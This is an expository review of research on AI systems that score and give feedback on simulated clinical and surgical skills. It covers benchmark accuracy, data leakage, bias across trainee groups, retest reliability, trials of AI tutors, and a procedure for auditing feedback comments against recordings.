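Some systems predict overall ratings of technique without checking individual steps. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 214 one-minute clips of simulated surgery for *SurgSkill-Bench*. At least two experts rated each clip from 1 to 5 on six scales, such as respect for tissue, instrument handling and flow of operation. Existing vision models turned 16 frames from each clip into numbers, and the researchers trained a small network to predict the experts' average ratings from those numbers.

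The accuracy of a model called VideoMAE depended heavily on which 16 frames the software used. With evenly spaced frames, its predictions were off by 0.51 points on average. When the software instead chose frames that differed noticeably from the ones before, the average error fell to 0.16 points. The AUROC, which is the chance that a clip with a high rating gets a higher prediction than one with a low rating, rose from 0.57 to 0.86 (guessing would give 0.5).

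These figures look much better than the SiMing results, but there are reasons to doubt them. An examiner would struggle to achieve an average error of 0.16, because when two raters differ by one point, each is half a point from their average. Dang and colleagues had incomplete records of who performed each clip, so they divided the clips at random between training and testing without separating the trainees. If one trainee appears in both sets, the software may learn to recognise her gloves or work surface and recall her usual rating. They also mention a baseline that always predicts the average rating but give no results for it.

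The highest AUROC, 0.88, came from systems that also read the experts' written comments. The same experts had given the ratings, so their comments may reveal the ratings. Dang and colleagues report these results separately for that reason. A school that wants software to score trainees before an expert has seen them would not have the comments.

"High" here means above the middle of this set of clips and "low" means at or below it, so neither label measures competence. Because the ratings don't cover individual steps, even an accurate prediction of "instrument handling: 2" would leave the trainee to work out what she had done wrong.

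### Results with newer models

SiMing-Bench is a poor guide to current systems on its own, since the newest commercial models it tested date from late 2025. Later results are mixed. In *Vision-Capable LLMs in Microsurgery*, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored photographs of 200 chicken-leg arteries stitched by surgeons of varying experience. One model matched the experts' agreed mark exactly on 66% of items and the other on 54%. Both did worse at giving numbers than at choosing categories. Photographs of finished work don't test whether a model can follow a procedure, but they avoid the problem of sampling frames from video, and the models still differed from the experts on at least a third of the marks.

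The pilot study *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance* did test procedures. Its software recognised 98% of the actions that trainees performed but detected only 58% of omissions. Kappa was 0.62 between the software and the experts and 0.78 between experts. This is far better than anything in SiMing-Bench, but the errors are dangerous because a trainee who forgets a step will often get credit for it. The software also gave each mark a confidence score. Scores were lower on average when it credited a missing action, but half of those mistakes had the maximum score. A school that sent only low-confidence marks to an examiner would therefore miss at least half of these mistakes.

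The most favourable step-level result still comes from OASIS, the Texas platform whose software agreed with human graders more closely than they agreed with each other. Shakur and colleagues also report that it matched the graders on 93% to 96% of individual items across different groups of students, before any correction for chance. Staff had rewritten the forms for the purpose, and Gemini scored the video directly instead of from a few stills. Comparison with SiMing-Bench suggests that preparation matters a great deal, although the students, skills and statistics also differed.

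Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so a school should run its own step-level check on the version it would use. For each step, it can take the trainees whom the examiners marked as missing it and count how many the software also marked as missing it. Then it can swap the software's step marks among trainees with the same software total and recalculate the agreement with the examiners. If agreement hardly falls, the software's step marks carry little information beyond the total and how hard each step usually is, and the school should not use them for feedback.

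## Testing other trainees, other rooms and later versions

A step-level check shows how one version of the software marks one set of trainees in one room. By next year, the school may have a new manikin and a different mix of trainees, and the company may have replaced the AI model. The software's scores will still look plausible even if they are no longer accurate.

Agreement between software and faculty can vary even when the room and the software stay the same. In Beijing, Gao and colleagues randomly assigned 92 medical students to one of three virtual patients. The ICC was 0.63 for one patient and 0.36 for another. With only 25 to 35 students per patient, chance may explain part of that gap, but a good result at one station may not apply to the next.

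### What differs between skills laboratories

The table lists ten differences that could affect scores at a catheter or resuscitation station.

| Difference | Checklist items it could distort | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | Glove touching the bed rail, compression depth | Film one performance from both positions at once and compare the marks |
| Lighting | Lubricant on the catheter tip, colour of the fluid | Repeat a performance in bright and dim light |
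| Manikin model | Urine return, balloon inflation, chest recoil | Have the same trainees use both manikins, in random order |
| Local form | Order of steps, credit for replacing a dirty glove | Score local recordings with the local form and compare with local examiners |
| Language | Consent, explanation, spoken safety checks | Perform one script in each language that trainees use |
| Accent | The same spoken items, names of drugs and equipment | Have several speakers perform one script, then count misheard phrases and lost marks |
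| Skin tone | Handwashing, pulse check and hand position with bare hands | Compare errors on bare-handed steps across groups |
| Body size | Straight elbows, steps hidden behind the trainee | Compare errors across heights and builds |
| Left-handedness | Which hand stays sterile, which side of the bed the trainee uses | Mirror recordings, then check real left-handed trainees |
| Disability | Time limits, posture, spoken steps | Agree adjustments with the trainee first, then have an examiner review every mark |

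Flipping a video left to right makes a right-handed trainee look left-handed, so a school can use any of its recordings to test whether handedness affects the software's marks. If the marks change, handedness or the reversed scene is affecting the software. Real left-handed trainees may also lay out their equipment differently, so the school still needs to include some of them in the test.

Skin tone is harder to test because people disagree about how to classify it. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated photographs of 90 hospital patients. Each annotator's ratings were consistent, but agreement between annotators was moderate to low, and they often rated patients who described themselves as dark-skinned as having lighter skin. A school should ask trainees to describe their own skin tone instead of relying on one member of staff to sort the recordings.

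Accent can affect scores without anyone noticing. Faculty in the Beijing study noticed occasional speech recognition errors, mostly with medical terms and fast speech, but nobody counted them systematically. The students had learned to repeat or rephrase a misheard question, which would take up time in an examination. Gao and colleagues want researchers to test whether accent, language proficiency and disability affect communication scores from either people or software.

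Purpose-built software can stop working entirely when the assessment form changes, because developers train it on fixed criteria. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (2026) proposes describing the criteria and performance levels in words, as is already done with general models, so that a trained system can score new items without further training.

### When the same trainee appears in training and testing

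Developers train purpose-built software on some recordings and test it on others. Data leakage occurs when the test recordings contain clues from the training data that the software wouldn't have in real use. Dang and colleagues risked this by dividing their surgical clips at random, which could put clips of the same trainee in both sets.

A program that rates surgical skill can be less accurate on surgeons it was not trained on. In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of a program that labels each video novice, intermediate or expert. They used JIGSAWS, a public collection of videos in which eight surgeons with different levels of experience repeatedly stitched, tied knots and passed needles on a practice model, using a surgical robot. When the researchers held out one attempt by every surgeon and trained on the rest, all 12 versions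 labelled every test video correctly. When they held out all of one surgeon's videos at a time, accuracy fell to between 75.0% and 97.3%, depending on the version and task.

The perfect scores were possible because all of a surgeon's attempts at a task have the same label, based on hours of robotic experience. Software could therefore get the label right by recognising the surgeon's tempo or way of holding the needle, without assessing skill. For this reason, Rezaei and colleagues base their claims about new surgeons only on the second test.

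Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, used the stitching videos from the same collection, but predicted an expert's ratings of each attempt. When every surgeon also appeared in the training data, the best of the seven models made predictions that had a correlation of 0.898 with the ratings. On new surgeons, its correlation fell to 0.568 and it ranked sixth. Another model's correlation barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.843.

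The harder test, on surgeons held out of training, is also imprecise here because JIGSAWS has only two experts and two intermediates. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) points out that holding out one expert leaves only one to learn from. A program that mislabelled every video from two of the eight surgeons would be 75% accurate.

Leakage doesn't always inflate results. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, used a language model to rate transcribed comments that surgeons made to trainees, then predicted the trainees' responses from the ratings. Keeping all the comments from one operation on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.012. But a school can't know in advance whether leakage will inflate its own results, and the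 problem is widespread. A review by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

Staff can cause a similar problem by adjusting a general model's instructions until it marks their test recordings well. Gao and colleagues avoided this by refining their instructions on earlier records from different students, cases and faculty.

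A school should ask the developer whether any trainee appears both in the recordings used to train the software and in those used to test it, and whether the test includes a site that supplied no training data. Testing on new trainees shows how the software handles people it was not trained on, and testing at a new site also shows how it handles different rooms, equipment and local habits. Human examiners have a similar problem when they mark students they have taught, because they may be marking partly from memory. Using examiners from another teaching group reduces this problem.

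### Bias in scoring surgical video

The best-known study of bias in this field, *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), tested a system called SAIS on surgeons removing the prostate with a robot. The researchers trained SAIS on video clips from the University of Southern California (USC) and tested it on clips from there and from hospitals in Gronau, Germany, and Houston. SAIS rated two parts of each stitch, handling the needle and driving it through tissue, as low or high skill, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of trained human raters.

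The researchers looked for "underskilling", which means rating good work as poor. They compared groups of surgeons by the share of the system's low-skill ratings that were correct.

| Skill and hospital | Surgeons with up to 100 robotic operations | More than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Needle driving, USC | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Needle driving, Houston | 0.57 | 0.80 |

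At USC, the less experienced surgeons fared worse in needle handling, and the more experienced ones fared worse in needle driving. In Houston, the less experienced surgeons fared worse in needle driving, and the gap was wider than at USC. SAIS's low-skill ratings were also less reliable for surgeons operating on smaller prostates. When the researchers tested SAIS on medical students stitching a model, its ratings were less reliable for men.

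These gaps should be interpreted cautiously. Only five surgeons were from Houston, so one of the two experience groups there had at most two people. At USC, the researchers split 78 videos from 19 surgeons into training and test data by video rather than by surgeon, so the same surgeon could appear in both.

The share of low-skill ratings that are correct can also differ between groups when the software is equally accurate for both. Suppose it correctly rates 80% of low-skill clips and 80% of high-skill clips in each group. If 60% of one group's clips are low-skill, about 86% of its low-skill ratings will be correct. If 40% of the other group's clips are low-skill, the figure is about 73%. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SAIS on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips overall, but the balance within each group may have differed. A school should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity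 across groups, because they don't depend on how many trainees in each group did well.

The attempted remedy, TWIX, trained SAIS both to rate the skill and to predict which video frames human raters considered important. At USC, it raised the share of correct low-skill ratings for the worst-affected groups by up to 32%. For needle driving, the worst-affected group by prostate size gained 19% at USC and 1% in Gronau, and some results in Houston got worse. Two other remedies, more training data and preliminary training on surgical videos, reduced underskilling more than TWIX did but made the system more likely to rate poor work as good. TWIX modestly reduced both errors.

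The researchers could not compare surgeons by race, sex or ethnicity because the groups were too small. Studies in medical education have the same difficulty. *What Platform Scores Miss* measured how well AI teaching agents taught students, and reports average quality scores of 79.1 for 7 male students and 80.1 for 15 female students. The paper warns that these similar averages are not evidence of equal treatment. With groups that small, a study would usually detect a gap only if it were about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

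### How many left-handed trainees are enough

Suppose a programme tests its software on nine left-handed trainees, and the software marks a step correctly for all nine. If the true error rate were 28%, nine correct marks in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The programme can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 28%.

| Left-handed trainees, no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
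|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |

A single error among 59 trainees would raise the limit above 5%, and the programme would need 93 trainees in total, with no further errors, to bring it back below 5%. If about one trainee in ten is left-handed, finding 59 left-handed trainees would require a cohort of roughly 590. That would take a school with 100 trainees a year about six years, so schools may have to pool their recordings.

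To check whether the software is less accurate for left-handed trainees, a study needs about 140 of them and 140 others. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15%. Checking whether the software overlooks left-handed trainees' mistakes is harder, because only trainees who make the mistake count towards the result. Staged errors can help, but 60 recordings of three left-handed nurses are much weaker evidence than recordings of 60 different people.

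Debelak and Ziegler suggest three checks for each group: whether the scores are accurate enough, whether they are about as accurate as those for other groups, and whether the software systematically marks the group too high or too low. A small school can run these checks and publish the counts, but it should describe the software as untested, rather than fair, for a subgroup of nine.

Testing individual human examiners this way is usually impossible. In Beijing, each faculty member scored 8 to 10 students, so a typical examiner might have seen only one left-handed student. An examiner could be biased against left-handed technique for an entire career without giving enough marks to reveal it. The school could get some evidence by asking examiners to score the same pairs of original and mirrored recordings, several weeks apart.

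### Scoring the same recording twice

Multimodal models can give the same recording different marks on different runs. Most published tests use written work, which is easier to process than video, and the results vary even then.

In the most reassuring example, *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model marked 435 geometry papers four times using 28 yes-or-no criteria. The average score stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40, but each run still differed from the human marks by about two points on average.

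*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) tested three adapted models five times each on 291 criteria. Their ICCs between runs were 0.79 to 0.87, but they repeated their marks exactly on only 36% to 50% of the criteria. An ICC gives credit for near misses, so it can be high even when individual marks change between runs. Exact agreement matters more for feedback on individual steps.

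A model's scores also depend on the instructions it is given. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 patient summaries by medical students, five times under each of four sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were almost perfectly repeatable under every set. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were less repeatable when the instructions contained neither worked examples nor a request to reason step by step. All four models agreed best with the experts when the instructions contained both. With those instructions, Claude matched the experts on 71% of marks and Mistral Large on 77%, so the most repeatable model was not the most accurate.

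Each set of five runs took only an hour or two, so the study could not detect a change in the model. In a study by Kocielnik and colleagues, two runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 1.00 on the six qualities it rated. Two other models using the same form agreed with GPT-4o only moderately, with average kappas of 0.53 and 0.60, although their ratings predicted trainees' responses about as well. A school that switched models and checked only the overall results would have missed the changes in individual marks. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend checking against human raters again whenever the scoring model changes.

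Using a dated version of a hosted model, as Stadler and colleagues did, reduces the risk that the model will change without notice, until the provider withdraws that version. Running an open model on the school's own computers gives more control, but Shakur and colleagues point out that such a system may still use an outside service for transcription or formatting, and that service can change separately.

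### A retest procedure and a rule for new versions

1. Choose about 60 recordings from the private reference set, including borderline performances and staged dangerous errors.
2. Score each recording three times on one day, once a week later and once a month later. Turn off any feature that reuses saved results. The OASIS command-line tool, for instance, stores results to avoid paying for the same request twice, so a repeat run could return the old mark and look perfectly consistent.
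3. Count how often each step's mark changes and how many trainees switch between pass and fail.
4. Repeat the scoring with two rewordings that examiners agree mean the same thing, and with the checklist items in a different order.
5. Compare every run with the reference marks.
6. On each examination day, score ten of the recordings before the first trainee and again after the last. If the marks have shifted, withhold the day's results until an examiner has checked them.

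The school should repeat steps 2 to 5 after any change to the model, instructions, frame rate or speech recogniser, and once a year in case the provider has made a change without announcing it. The school can use the new version for practice feedback if its marks differ from the old version's no more often than two runs of the old version differed from each other, and if it catches every staged error that the old version caught.

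If the new version fails either condition, the school needs to validate it again with new recordings, independent examiner marks and new checks on subgroups. The new marks may be better than the old ones, but the school should confirm that on recordings that nobody has used to adjust the software. For pass or fail decisions, the school should always revalidate the software when the company replaces the model, or when the school changes the form, manikin or camera position, or starts testing a different type of trainee. The old recordings can't show how the software will handle a manikin that doesn't appear in them.

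Examiners' marking can also change. The Hallym instructors disagreed with their own earlier marks on about one step in 12, and a school may replace half its examiners in a year without checking whether the new ones mark differently. Schools could check by having new examiners score some of the same 60 recordings before their first examination.

### Recordings that the software cannot score

Researchers, including the Ruijin team and Huang and colleagues, often leave failed or unclear recordings out of their agreement figures, but a school has to give every trainee a result.

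Suppose 100 trainees take a station, the software fails on 10 recordings, and its pass or fail result matches the reference for 81 of the other 90. Agreement is usually calculated without the failed recordings, which gives 90% here, but only 81% of trainees received a correct result from the software. The school should report both figures and the reason for each failure, and give the affected trainees an examiner's mark or a retake without penalty.

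It should also compare failure rates between groups. If 6 of the 10 failures came from 20 trainees with a particular accent, those trainees had a 30% failure rate, compared with 5% for everyone else. The agreement figure for the remaining 90 recordings would not show this difference.

Failures by human examiners are harder to count because an examiner who misses a step can still fill in the box, as the Dublin assessors did. If examiners could mark "cannot tell" in live examinations, as in the reference set, the school could count these cases and compare them with the software's failures.

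## Feedback to trainees and how it can go wrong

Software can mark every step correctly and still teach badly, for example by listing nine faults at once or showing a red cross with no hint of what to change. Trainees can also improve while using software whose marks are often wrong, because it gets them to repeat the procedure. A school therefore has to compare the comments with the recordings to check that they are accurate, and separately test trainees later, without the software, to see whether they have learned.

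### Six ways a comment can mislead

The most dangerous mistake the software can make is to pass an unsafe step. For example, a trainee's glove might touch the bed rail just before she picks up the catheter. If the software misses the contact and she reads that her sterile technique was good, she has no reason to rewatch the recording, and a teacher reading the comments would find nothing to question.

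Software can also flag a correctly performed step as an error. For example, if it assumes the wrong distance to the manikin, it may measure every chest compression as about 9% shallower than it is. A trainee who follows this feedback could press as deep as 6.6 cm, past the recommended maximum.

A fluent explanation may not match the video. "You waited for urine, advanced the catheter and then inflated the balloon" describes good practice, and a language model could write it without any video. If the trainee inflated the balloon first, the detail in the comment may make her doubt her own memory. In the ClinicalSkillQA competition, a system that ordered frames no better than chance still wrote plausible explanations.

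All-or-nothing marks hide progress. Suppose a trainee forgets to clean the skin in her first week, cleans in the wrong direction in her second, and gets two of the three cleaning strokes right in her third. A tick-or-cross form shows three identical crosses. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice system that marks each checklist item as completed or missed, although it also writes a summary that can mention steps done poorly. The Nanjing software that gave no credit for compressions with bent elbows had the same fault. Paper checklists often have it too, but an examiner can add a remark.

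AI feedback may cover only what the software can measure. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) lists the six fixed sentences used by an AI tutor for brain tumour surgery at McGill University in Montreal. They cover bleeding, damage to healthy tissue, the distance between the instruments, and force, but not how much tumour is left. If a student makes several errors at once, the tutor mentions only the one that ranks highest.

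Finally, trainees can learn to behave in ways that raise their AI score without improving their skill. For example, they may say "I am keeping the field sterile" every time, even after their gloves have touched something unsterile. An examiner in the room could see the gloves and notice the error.

### Which mistakes matter at which stage

Software that is useful to a beginner can mislead a trainee who is nearly competent. Suppose it notices 80% of the steps a trainee misses in a 20-step procedure and wrongly criticises 5% of the steps she does correctly.

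| Average per attempt | Beginner who misses 8 steps | Trainee who misses 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct criticisms | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong criticisms | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Share of criticisms that are wrong | 9% | 54% |
| Missed steps that the software passes | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Most of the AI's criticism of beginners is right, but beginners can't tell which comments are wrong, so convincing false explanations harm them most. All-or-nothing marks also harm beginners most, because they are the ones with partial skills. For nearly competent trainees, more than half the criticisms are wrong, and acting on them could spoil good technique. Velicki and colleagues want a teacher to decide whether an unusual movement in surgery reflects poor technique or a sensible adaptation, a question that comes up more as trainees gain experience.

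Unsafe passes become rarer as trainees improve, but they matter most just before a trainee starts work with patients, when a contaminated glove could cause an infection. Narrow comments and performing for the camera probably do most harm to people who practise alone with the same software for months. These are inferences from how the errors work, and the trials of AI tutors can't confirm them because they mostly recruited junior medical students.

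### Trials of AI tutors in simulated surgery

Much of the controlled evidence comes from the McGill laboratory, where students remove a virtual brain tumour with a suction tool in one hand and forceps in the other. Software called ICEMS scores their technique several times a second, from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). In some trials, surgeons who didn't know how each student had trained also rated videos of the procedure, using a seven-point version of the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS).

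Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, assigned 23 students to an AI tutor, 24 to remote teaching by senior neurosurgery residents, and 23 to no feedback. Each student did five practice operations and then a more realistic one. After each practice, the AI tutor compared four of the student's measurements with expert levels. By the end of practice, the average ICEMS score was 0.14 in the AI group, −0.62 in the group taught by residents, and −0.56 in the group with no feedback. On the realistic operation, the AI group averaged 0.53 higher than the group taught by residents.

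The gap in the surgeons' ratings was much smaller, 4.63 against 4.40 (95% interval for the difference −0.59 to 1.06). The ICEMS score probably favoured the AI group, because the same laboratory built the tutor and the scoring software, and the residents didn't know which measurements counted. The score may also miss some of what the residents taught. Their students scored no higher on it than those without feedback, but the surgeons rated their instrument handling more than a point higher.

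A follow-up, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023), examined how teaching four measurements affected the rest of the students' performance. It compared AI-taught students with students who had no feedback, using 14 neurosurgeons as the benchmark. Fifty-two measurements that the tutor did not teach changed in the AI group alone. The AI-taught students did less damage to healthy brain than those without feedback, but they moved their dominant hand and removed tumour more slowly. The gap in removal speed was about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate. The researchers tested 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine would have changed by chance, far fewer than 52.

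In a later trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), 33 students received spoken AI prompts during the operation, 32 were taught by a resident beside them, and 32 received only a report after each attempt. On the fifth practice, the AI group scored 0.33 higher on ICEMS than the group taught by residents. The three groups did not differ significantly on the realistic operation.

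Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that ICEMS and OSATS scores may be interchangeable because they were significantly correlated. But the correlation was only 0.224, so each score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The two surgeons who gave the OSATS ratings also hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.02), and such unreliable ratings could hide a real difference between the groups.

### Combining the AI tutor with a teacher

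Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested combining software with a teacher in 87 students. When ICEMS detected an error, one group heard a sentence of feedback from the software, another heard a resident read out the same sentence, and the third heard a resident explain the problem in his own words. ICEMS counted an error when a student strayed more than one standard deviation from the expert level for over a second.

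The personalised group scored highest on the realistic operation, 0.20 above the software-only group and 0.18 above the group whose residents read the script. Davidovic and colleagues analysed the same students and found that the software-only group pressed 1.68 times as hard with the suction tool as the personalised group.

This is good evidence that adding a teacher to this software helps, but weaker evidence that adding the software to a teacher helps, because no group had a teacher without it. A single resident taught the whole personalised group, so his teaching skill may explain part of the gain. ICEMS also determined when the students got help and then produced their marks. On the sixth practice, after the help had stopped, the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, and Giglio and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. The personalised group also reported more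 frustration and similar emotions than the software-only group, and found the task harder.

The table shows these results alongside those of a 2025 trial by Sun and colleagues, as Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) report them in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*.

| Trial | Groups | ICEMS, realistic operation | OSATS |
|---|---|---|---|
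| Fazlollahi and colleagues, 2022 | AI tutor 23, remote teacher 24, no feedback 23 | AI ahead by 0.53 and 0.49 | 4.63, 4.40, 3.86 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024 | AI prompts 33, teacher in the room 32, report afterwards 32 | −0.23, −0.26, −0.34 | 4.30, 4.11, 3.47 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | AI tutor 41, teacher 41, self-study 42 | Not used | AI 3.90, teacher 4.20 |
| Giglio and colleagues, 2025 | AI alone 30, teacher reading AI's words 29, teacher using own words 28 | −0.35, −0.32, −0.14 | Not reported |

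Shah and colleagues pooled three of these trials, leaving out the Yilmaz trial, and found no significant difference between AI and human teaching. The average means little because the ICEMS results conflicted strongly and the "human" side includes the residents who read out the software's sentences. In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) pooled a different set of studies and found that AI tutoring raised OSATS ratings by 0.20 points. They rate the certainty as low, say one study with a high risk of bias drove the result, and do not support replacing instructors.

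The McGill tutors predate current general-purpose AI models, which can write much more varied feedback. More varied feedback does not necessarily teach better, and it can also contain more kinds of errors.

### What an OSCE practice platform improved

Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance*, ran a larger trial in France between November 2023 and January 2024. For two and a half months, 125 medical students had access to an AI practice platform, and 122 had standard training only. Faculty then scored both groups in an OSCE. The median score was 11.4 for the platform group and 10.7 for the standard-training group (p = 0.02; 95% interval for the difference, 0 to 1.2).

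*Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Xi, 2026) describes a platform where students could work through 16 written cases in typed conversations and receive scores and comments from GPT-4. Faculty who did not know which students had used the platform marked the OSCE, on a scale that Xi gives as 20 points. The trial therefore shows a small gain in examination performance, but not that GPT-4's marks were accurate. Students might have gained as much from rehearsing the 16 cases without scores.

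The groups did not differ at one station that tested a hand skill, examining the ear with an otoscope. This is to be expected, since the platform had no data on how anyone held an instrument. Some students in the comparison group may have used AI tools on their own, which would have narrowed the gap at the other stations.

A Swedish study comes closer to separating the effect of feedback from that of practice. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, Borg and colleagues (2026) had 115 students take histories in the same virtual cases, some of them with a talking robot as the patient. Sixty-one students received AI comments after each conversation with the robot, and 54 did not. A rheumatologist who didn't know which students had received comments then scored each student with an actor. The students who had received comments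 averaged 7.39 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.68. Students were assigned to the groups by hospital site rather than at random, so differences between the sites could explain some of the gap.

There is less evidence on AI feedback in nursing. *A Rapid Systematic Review of AI‐Generated and Human‐Generated Real‐Time Feedback* found nine studies in nursing education, only two of which tested AI-generated feedback. *Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs*, a later crossover trial with 65 nursing students, found that communication and clinical decisions improved when ChatGPT gave feedback during virtual reality stations. The paper concludes that the feedback itself needs rigorous evaluation.

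### Frequent imperfect comments or rare expert ones

Most trainees who practise alone get no comments. Supporters of AI feedback argue that a hundred comments of mixed quality must be better than one excellent comment from a busy teacher, and some evidence supports them. In the 2022 McGill trial, students without feedback made no progress on ICEMS over five attempts. The Swedish students did better with comments than without. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which AI feedback helped surgical trainees who had started with lower scores.

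Frequent feedback can make up for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. Suppose software judges a step correctly on 80% of attempts and errs at random. If a trainee does the step the same way five times, the majority verdict will be right about 94% of the time, slightly better than one verdict from a teacher who is right 90% of the time. But if the software misjudges the step because the trainee's shoulder blocks the camera each time, all five verdicts will be wrong.

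Every group in a surgical trial had the same number of attempts, so the trials did not test frequency. They compared the software with a teacher who was available just as often, which few schools can provide. A direct test would have one group practise with the software for a month, a second do the same practice plus one session with a teacher, and a third do the practice alone. Some weeks later, examiners who don't know which group each trainee was in would score everyone without the software.

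Until someone runs that trial, frequent comments from the software seem reasonable for beginners learning the order of steps, where it makes few mistakes and a teacher can spot them. They are risky for sterile technique if the software regularly overlooks contamination, because trainees would be reassured about the same error each time they practised.

### Whether trainees believe the comments

In *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* (Bauermann, Rotthoff and colleagues, 2025), 82 German students watched a four-minute video of another student advising a patient about a tick bite. They imagined themselves in that student's place while an on-screen avatar gave them measurements, such as the share of time spent in eye contact, and then advice for next time. The median trust rating was 4 out of 6 for the measurements and 5 for the advice.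 Some students complained that they couldn't do much with bare percentages.

One comment put eye contact at about 90% overall and 40% for the first two minutes. A student took this to mean that the opening had been poor and planned to improve it. On that reading, the figures can't both be right. With 40% in the first two minutes, a four-minute conversation could average at most 70%, and reaching 90% would take at least 12 minutes. The comment may have meant something else, in which case the student misunderstood it. The student in the video had also been told to make little eye contact. A doctor wrote the comments from software measurements, but the viewers believed that AI had produced everything.

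Students can also trust AI feedback too little. *User Acceptance of an AI-Powered Medical History–Taking Training System* suggests that students may doubt all of a system's feedback when it fails to credit questions they know they asked. The eight students interviewed for *Generative AI Factors, Cognitive Engagement, and Patient Safety Learning in Medical Education* compared AI answers with their supervisors' views and their own reasoning, and hesitated to trust an answer that came without a justification. Hesitating over unjustified answers is sensible, but it gives little protection against a well-written false justification.

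These studies record what students say about feedback, which is weak evidence of what they do with it. In *Ambient Listening Devices as a Feedback Tool in the Simulated Learning Environment*, learners considered AI comments on their simulated consultations accurate, but a learner who missed an error is unlikely to notice that the software missed it too. To test directly whether trainees check feedback, a teacher could show them a recording with five comments, one of them false, count how many find the false one, and then explain the exercise.

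### Rating how a comment is delivered

Kocielnik and colleagues studied what trainee surgeons did after hearing a comment, which is closer to what a school needs to know. They used GPT-4o to rate 4,210 remarks that human trainers had made during live operations on six qualities: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. Trainees more often changed what they were doing after remarks rated higher for timeliness or actionability (rate ratios of 1.24 and 1.22). They made fewer changes after encouraging remarks, probably because trainers often used these to approve of what the trainee was already doing.

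Two people with relevant knowledge also rated 30 of the remarks. Weighted kappa between GPT-4o's ratings and the average of theirs ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability, about as high as the kappa between the two people. These estimates are quite uncertain because they rest on only 30 remarks.

These ratings measure how well a comment is delivered, not whether it is true. "Lower the penis now" is clear, urgent and easy to act on, but it is wrong if the trainee has already done it. If the pattern holds for machine-generated comments, the false ones that are delivered best would be the most likely to change what trainees do, so a school should check whether comments are true before trying to make them more persuasive.

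### Auditing comments against the video

The following audit takes two teachers a few days and covers human comments as well as the software's.

1. Choose about 60 recordings from the school's own practice sessions, each of a different trainee and from every stage of training. Add staged recordings of dangerous errors and report them separately. Sixty trainees with a few comments each tell a school more than ten trainees with many, because the software may repeat one mistake throughout a recording.
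2. Ask both teachers to watch each recording and list the errors they see, with times, before they read any comments. Otherwise the software's comments will steer what they look for.
3. Mix in comments that other teachers have written on some of the same recordings, typed in the same format, so that the auditors judge both kinds without knowing the source.
4. Split each comment into its claims. "Your left glove touched the rail, so you should have changed it" makes one claim about what happened and another about what to do.
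5. Find the moment in the video that each claim describes. Label the claim as true, false, true but bad advice, or impossible to judge from the recording. Have a third teacher settle disagreements.
6. Go back to the list of errors from step 2 and mark those that received no comment. Note also whether the software mentioned a trivial fault and left out a dangerous one.
7. Show the auditors some comments beside two recordings with the same marks and ask which one each comment describes. If they can only guess, the software is writing general advice that would fit almost anyone.
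8. Report the results for each step of the procedure and each stage of training, with the counts.

Step 6 is easy to leave out, but it can change the verdict on the software. Suppose the teachers find 250 errors, and the software makes 200 criticisms, of which 170 match those errors and 30 are wrong. A school that checked only these criticisms would report that 85% were correct, but it would not know that the software had missed 80 of the 250 errors (32%).

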